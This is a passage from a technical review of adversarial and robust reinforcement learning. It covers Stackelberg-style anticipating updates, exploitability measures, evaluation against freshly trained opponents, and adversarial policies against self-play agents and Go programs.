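The second term is the reaction term. The number λ makes the matrix invertible but also weakens the anticipation, so the update approaches an ordinary policy gradient as λ grows. In the one-parameter example, training converges at every adversary speed for any λ up to 2. At λ = 50, the adversary must learn at least 0.46 times as fast as the controller for convergence, which is almost the same requirement as with no anticipation.

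In the adversary's objective, α is again the weight on the controller's loss. The other part of the objective is the best return any controller could get, which Huang and colleagues estimate by training a third policy in each environment the adversary creates.

In one of their tests, a car must merge onto a highway while the adversary sets the aggressiveness of another car. The zero-sum adversary, updated three times for each controller update, learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane, and from then on the controller only drove into the end of the ramp. With α = ½ and the anticipating update, the controller learned to cross the middle lane straight into the far one. It also performed better at levels of aggressiveness it had not encountered in training.

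Most of this gain probably comes from the objective, since a controller that perfectly anticipates a blocked lane still cannot merge. A lunar lander simulation, in which the adversary delays the controller's commands by up to ten steps, supports this reading. With the anticipating update used throughout, α = 0.4 and 0.5 produced robust controllers, while α = 0.6 and 1 produced overly cautious ones. The game is zero-sum at α = 1, so anticipation alone did not prevent excessive caution.

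Huang and colleagues also kept α at ½ and changed only the learning rule. Training was steadier and results varied less between random seeds with the anticipating update than with alternating steps or with three adversary steps per controller step. Training the adversary for longer could not replace the reaction term here, because the two sides have different objectives.

### Anticipation in a zero-sum game

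Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) do not change the objective in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*. They start from MADDPG, a standard method in which the players' policies learn from a shared Q-function by simultaneous gradient steps. In their version, ST-MADDPG, one player is the leader and updates its policy using the total derivative.

They expect the leader to benefit, citing the same comparison of Stackelberg and Nash payoffs as Huang and colleagues. But in a zero-sum game, the two payoffs are equal whenever a Nash equilibrium exists. If the leader does better, it must be because the follower lags during training or because training reaches a different local solution.

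Training a player as the leader helped in their experiments. In one game, a spring connects two carts, each balancing a pole, and a player wins by toppling the other's pole. Over 320 games between policies trained from different seeds, player 1 averaged 49.8 points after ordinary training and 135 after training as the leader. Player 2's largest win fell from 877 points to 87. When player 1 had only 30% of its opponent's force, training it as the leader made the game roughly even, with an average of 4.57 points.

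A more typical robustness test used a one-legged hopping robot and an adversary that pushes on its foot. Yang and colleagues trained 20 pairs of policies with each method.

| Disturbance in the test | Ordinary MADDPG | Robot as leader |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 1,602 | 5,114 |
| None | 2,437 | 5,415 |
| Random, up to 0.1 newtons | 2,424 | 5,463 |
| Random, up to 10 newtons | 1,991 | 4,928 |

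*Average reward of the hopping robot.*

The leader's advantage is nearly as large without any disturbance, so much of the gain seems to come from better hopping in general. The leader's scores against the trained adversary also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3,333. The setting λ = 5,000 is puzzling because it nearly removes the reaction term unless the second derivatives are of a similar size. The published results don't report the size of those derivatives.

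As an alternative, Yang and colleagues also tried giving the adversary ten times as many update steps as the robot, using PPO, another standard algorithm. The robot's score rose only from 474 to 522, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that the total derivative is more effective for a similar amount of computation. But the comparison uses different base algorithms, and PPO did much worse than MADDPG to begin with. A fairer test would have given MADDPG's adversary the extra steps.

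In Yang and colleagues' most complex task, two robot arms fence. They tested 70 attackers against a protector that follows hand-written rules. The two best attackers had trained as leaders, and both had learned to lure the protector into an awkward pose before striking. The five best all came from settings in which the protector was not the leader. In every setting, many attackers remained cautious, and some of the aggressive ones did badly, so leading improved the best results more reliably than the typical ones.

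In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) train a policy against an adversary that changes the policy's observations to alter its output as much as possible. Training penalises the policy for that change in output. The adversary takes only a few gradient steps, so it never finishes its search. The policy anticipates those steps because its gradient accounts for how each one depends on the policy.

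The one-parameter example shows why this can help. If the adversary starts at ξ = 0 and covers only 40% of the distance to its best response, then ξ = −0.4u and the direct gradient is +0.2u, which points away from the optimum. Including the dependence of ξ on u gives −0.28u, which points towards it. If a fraction q of the distance remains, the direct gradient is wrong by 2qu and the corrected one by 2q²u. When the adversary has nearly reached its best response, q is small and the correction hardly matters.

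In an ablation on simulated traffic lights, Bukharin and colleagues trained ten policies with and without the anticipating gradient. The policies trained with it did better when car speeds changed and when observations were noisy. Because the policy minimizes the same penalty that the adversary maximizes, this gain can be attributed to correcting for the adversary's incomplete search.

### A critic that leads

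Many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, a network that estimates the value function or Q-function from which the policies learn. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the critic the leader in *MAGICS*. The controller comes second and the disturbance last, consistent with the max-min formulation of reachability. However, the disturbance network receives only the state, not the controller's action.

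Only the critic follows a total derivative. The controller takes ordinary gradient steps, and the disturbance takes faster ones, as Fiez and Ratliff recommend. The critic minimises its prediction error, which neither policy optimises, so its reaction term remains even when both policies have converged. Training the adversary for longer therefore cannot replace the critic's anticipation.

Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one if it starts close enough to a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. The disturbance must learn sufficiently faster than the controller, the critic's step size must shrink relative to the controller's, and the gradient noise must have zero mean. The proof also assumes that the reward curves downwards in the controller's parameters near the equilibrium. For a fixed critic, this makes the two policies a local Nash equilibrium, so the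 origin in the one-parameter example would not qualify. The theorem doesn't establish that a suitable equilibrium exists, how close to it training must start, or how good the resulting controller is.

Their experiments separate the effect of the critic's anticipation from that of the faster disturbance. They added each method to two standard algorithms, A2C and SAC, and tested every trained controller against every trained disturbance. The two tasks were to swing up and balance a pendulum and to make a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run.

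| Task and base algorithm | Equal learning rates | Faster disturbance | Faster disturbance and leading critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 53.0% | 36.4% | 67.4% |
| Pendulum, SAC | 60.3% | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Cheetah, A2C | 336 | 285 | 968 |
| Cheetah, SAC | 990 | 1,207 | 1,444 |

*Each controller's lowest average result against the three trained disturbances: win rate for the pendulum, reward for the cheetah.*

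Speeding up the disturbance made the controller worse in three of the four cases, although theory favours doing so. Anticipation in the critic more than offset this, but the overall gain on the pendulum with SAC was only three percentage points.

The researchers also trained a four-legged robot in simulation to stay upright against pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then pulled on the real robot from different angles. With their method, the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while it fell at a lower peak force with a controller from an earlier method. The earlier method used separate gradients and alternating updates, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. The person's pulls also differed between the two runs.

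### The cost of anticipation

Computing the reaction term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives. For a network with n parameters, this matrix has n² entries, so 10,000 parameters give 100 million entries. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be prohibitively slow for large networks.

Yang and colleagues avoid writing out the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds the required product by repeated approximation. Five rounds were enough, and the total computation was about that of 7.5 ordinary gradients. Training as a whole took only about twice as long, because most of the time goes into simulating runs. In MAGICS, an anticipating step takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one with A2C and 10.5 times as much with SAC. Approximating the second derivatives with products of first derivatives reduces the SAC figure to 1.8.

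Some methods leave out the reaction term to save computation. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats learning a simulator as a game between a policy trained to maximize reward in the simulator and a simulator trained to predict the data the policy collects. Learning was slow when both players took single gradient steps and unstable when both jumped to their best responses. The researchers therefore let one player change slowly while the other trains almost to its best response, and drop the reaction term. Their algorithms learned from less data than earlier ones. But the two players have different objectives, so the missing term is generally not zero.

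A leader also has to know its opponent's parameters and second derivatives, which it can get easily when one program trains both players but cannot get when each player learns only from its own experience. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study this second case in games with finitely many states and actions. They look for coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different policy while the others play as before.

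They prove, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that independent learners cannot find accurate equilibria of this kind in polynomial time in games where the players' interests are not exactly opposed. They also give an algorithm that needs somewhat more than polynomial time. In a game of H steps, the algorithm's error after T episodes is at most proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). With ten steps, halving this bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes.

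Two-player zero-sum games are easier, and Yorulmaz and colleagues point to several independent learning algorithms with proven guarantees for them. When the adversary maximises something other than the controller's loss, as in RRL-Stack, the game falls outside this easier class. The hardness result concerns the worst case over all such games, so a particular robot's training problem may still be easy.

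## Guarantees against an adversary that responds to the finished policy

The controller usually stops learning before anyone relies on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that designers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults. Freezing the policy commits the controller to it, so the controller is the leader regardless of the order of play assumed in training.

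Let J(π, σ) be the controller's expected total reward when it follows policy π and the adversary follows policy σ. The controller's guarantee is its payoff against a best response:

G(π) = min over σ of J(π, σ)

G is a minimum over everything the adversary could do, so the guarantee also covers wind and friction if they stay within the adversary's limits, even though they are not chosen in response to the controller.

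### Exploitability

If the game has a value v, the exploitability of the controller's policy is v − G(π), the amount by which its guarantee falls short of the best possible one. In the one-step game from the first section, the controller's first action earns 0 or 3 and its second earns 2 or −1, depending on the adversary's action. The value is 1. Suppose training ends with a controller that plays its first action 80% of the time and an adversary that plays each action half the time. The controller's average payoff is then 1.3, which is above the value. But an adversary that always plays its first action reduces the controller's average payoff to 0.4, so the controller's exploitability is 0.6.

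In most problems v is unknown, but the players' total exploitability can be measured without it. The controller's best response to the evenly mixing adversary earns 1.5. The gap between the two best-response payoffs, 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, equals the controller's exploitability of 0.6 plus the adversary's of 0.5. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) call this sum NashConv in *Approximate Exploitability* and divide it by the number of players to get the exploitability of the pair. Both quantities are zero only at a saddle point.

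The best response must use only the information that the real adversary will have. To compute exact best responses in games with simultaneous moves, *NashDreamer* (2026) orders the two moves but hides the first from the player who moves second. Hiding the move matters only if the first player randomises, because an adversary can already predict a deterministic player's action.

### Training fresh opponents

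Once the controller's policy is fixed, finding the adversary's best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. In a small game, a computer can solve it exactly by working backwards from the end. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, do this in under two minutes for games with millions of distinguishable situations. For larger games, *NashPG* (2025) trains an opponent from scratch against the frozen policy. A robot designer can do the same with several algorithms and random starting points, and record the controller's lowest average payoff against any of the resulting opponents.

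This estimate is optimistic. Whatever opponent σ̂ the search finds,

J(π, σ̂) ≥ G(π)

because G is the minimum over all opponents. Training more opponents can lower the estimate towards G, but a failure to find a damaging opponent doesn't prove that none exists.

Using several algorithms helps because each can miss weaknesses that another finds. Timbers and colleagues tested two methods on simple poker policies whose NashConv they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, their learned opponent recovered 69% of the exact figure, while a search designed for poker recovered 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned opponent recovered 99% and the poker search only 65%.

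Matches against existing opponents can be even more misleading. In a small poker game, a policy that Timbers and colleagues trained lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong player, but best responses to it would have won an average of 2.39.

They also suggest recording how much training an opponent needs to exploit the policy. A chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find.

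### The guarantee that comes with each solution

At an exact saddle point, the controller's policy guarantees the value of the game, and no other policy guarantees more. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on this fact, but notes that the guaranteed win rate varies from game to game. In a game that favours the opponent, even the best policy may lose most of the time.

A local equilibrium rules out only small improvements by the adversary. Suppose the payoff is

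−u² + 3ξ⁴ + 4ξ³ − 12ξ²

The pair u = 0, ξ = 1 is a local saddle point with a payoff of −5. An adversary that starts from a positive ξ and takes small gradient steps settles there. One that starts from a negative ξ settles at ξ = −2, where the payoff is −32. Because the payoff is separable, u = 0 is the controller's best action in both cases, and an adversary that settles at ξ = 1 only makes the estimate of the controller's guarantee wrong. In a problem that isn't separable, the controller may also have prepared for the wrong disturbance. Gleave and colleagues expect new opponents to expose local equilibria, because these opponents start from random points that are probably far from where the original adversary settled.

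A randomised equilibrium guarantees the value only on average. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors, for example, still loses a third of the rounds.

A Stackelberg leader's policy has the highest guarantee of all the policies available to the controller, because the leader maximises the guarantee G directly. This holds even without a saddle point. The tilting platform game has no saddle point in fixed actions, yet leaving the side thruster off guarantees a payoff of 0.866. An exact max-min solution has a guarantee by definition. Guo and colleagues argue that solving the max-min problem alone cannot provide a robustness guarantee, because the solution need not be a Nash equilibrium, but their objection applies only to training that stops at a local solution.

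That guarantee assumes a follower that minimises the controller's payoff. In the earlier motor example with different objectives, the adversary's objective penalised its disturbance, and the controller, as leader, chose u = ⅓ and received ⅙. If the adversary instead minimised the controller's payoff and could choose any ξ between −1 and 1, it would respond to u = ⅓ by disabling the motor with ξ = −1, and the controller would receive −1/18.

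A controller trained without accounting for the disturbance has no guarantee against an adversary that responds to it, so the designer has to measure its performance against one. The nominal-matrix approximation is a partial exception, because the loss bound limits how much performance the approximation can lose.

Stopping training early can also invalidate a guarantee. Anderson and colleagues explain that with a single player, a Q-function that is accurate in the states the final policy visits still predicts that policy's reward, but a second player can steer the game into states that training never explored. In a war game with about a billion states, one side's policy earned less against some of 16 hand-written opponents than its Q-function predicted. After they included those opponents in training, the policy earned at least the predicted reward against all 16, though the guarantee does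 not extend to other opponents.

### Eight algorithms on eight games

Plaksin and Kalev compared eight training methods using fresh opponents. Five of their games come from the literature on differential games. The other three use simulated machines, and in these the adversary pushes the tip of a pendulum, pushes the tail of a swimming robot, or controls one joint of a running "cheetah".

They ran each algorithm five times on each game. After each run, they froze one player, trained opponents against it with six standard algorithms under various settings, and kept its worst result. They then did the same for the other player and took the difference between the two results as the pair's exploitability. For each algorithm, they reported the best, average and worst exploitability across the five runs.

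| Algorithm | How the players learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2xDDQN | Independently, each with its own Q-function | Among the worst three |
| RARL | Alternately, switching every 1,000 steps, as in Pinto and colleagues' method | Among the worst three |
| NashDQN | From a shared Q-function, with a randomised equilibrium at each step | Among the worst three |
| MADDPG | With policy networks and Q-functions that take both players' actions | Good on average in several games, but unstable between runs |
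| MADQN | Each with its own Q-function of both players' actions | Generally better than the four above |
| CounterDQN | As in MADQN, but the second player sees the first one's action | Worse than MADQN in six games |
| IDQN | From a shared Q-function, with deterministic policies | Best, together with DIDQN |
| DIDQN | As in IDQN, with a separate part of the Q-function for each player's action | Best, and clearly ahead of IDQN on the pendulum |

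Plaksin and Kalev attribute the poor results of 2xDDQN and RARL to overfitting, in which a player adapts to its training partner and loses the ability to resist other opponents. RARL may also have done poorly because its training was short. It used PPO and, like every other algorithm they tested, trained for 50,000 steps. Gleave and colleagues ran PPO for 20 million steps to train each of their opponents, though in more complicated games.

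According to Plaksin and Kalev, NashDQN is probably weak because its policies randomise and so are meant to do well on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the algorithm as a way to find Nash equilibria and tests it on two-player video games. Plaksin and Kalev's evaluation scores a policy by its worst total reward. If that total comes from a single run instead of an average over many, the evaluation penalises a randomised policy for bad luck.

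The fresh opponents trained for only 25,000 to 50,000 steps each, so the estimated guarantees may be too high for every algorithm. The estimates can be partly checked in three of the games, whose exact values are known. No policy can guarantee more than the value, so an estimate clearly above it would show that the opponents had not learned a best response.

CounterDQN is the algorithm most directly relevant to sequential play. But its second player's policy takes the first player's action as input, so Plaksin and Kalev had to train the players in turn, giving each half the learning steps. They conclude that extra learning steps apparently helped more than information about the opponent's action.

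This is a reason not to spend half of a fixed budget on a second round of training, but it is little reason not to plan for the adversary's response, because MADQN, IDQN and DIDQN also plan for it. In all three, the controller picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, as if it were moving first. NashDQN, which solves each step as a simultaneous game, was among the worst performers.

Sequential training also had little chance to show a benefit in these games. In at least seven of the eight, the players' actions enter the equations of motion through separate terms and the reward depends only on the state. Isaacs' condition therefore holds, and with short steps neither player can gain much by seeing the other's action. A game like the tilting platform, where the order of play matters at every step length, would test sequential training better.

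### Opponents trained against self-play policies

In self-play, a program learns by playing against current or earlier versions of itself. Gleave and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had trained this way for simulated robot contests. They froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it, using less than 3% as many training steps. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal one. It won by confusing the runner, not by blocking well. A runner that couldn't see the blocker's position won 99% of its games against the new blocker.

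Retraining the runner against this opponent cut the opponent's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues then trained another opponent against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. A runner retrained only against an adversarial opponent also lost its ability to play against the normal one.

The new opponents did much worse in a wrestling game between four-legged robots than in the same game between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what the policy observes. The two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, but if this explanation is right, a controller whose adversary chooses only one or two forces may be harder to attack.

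PATROL tries to prevent such failures by training several policies for each player and matching each one against its strongest opponent in the pool. In six games, new opponents beat the resulting policies less often on average than the opponents from training did, whereas new opponents beat policies from ordinary self-play more often than the original ones did. Guo and colleagues also prove that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium under certain assumptions, but tests with a few attacks can't confirm a guarantee against every possible opponent.

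Programs that play Go far better than any human have the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading program, despite not playing Go well. In Go the players take turns and see every move, so a deterministic saddle point exists. The failure must therefore come from how the program learned, not from a mistaken assumption about the order of play.

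Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to its training. The original opponent then stopped winning, but after further training it won 92% of games, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and retraining the program for nine rounds. The last attacker still won up to 90% of games, using 26% of the computation spent on the program.
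- They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to an adapted opponent.

Retraining made attacks harder. One opponent, trained separately after the nine rounds with less than 5% of the program's training computation, won 81% of games, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train against, which took 18 times as much computation as the retraining.

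More recent measurements suggest that self-play doesn't have to produce exploitable policies. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, and calculated exploitability exactly instead of relying on trained opponents. Methods built on game theory, including some that repeatedly compute best responses, did no better than well-tuned self-play with general-purpose algorithms such as PPO. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned these simpler algorithms badly, partly by rewarding randomness in their policies too little. Their result makes it more likely that RARL's poor performance in Plaksin and Kalev's experiments came partly from its standard PPO settings.
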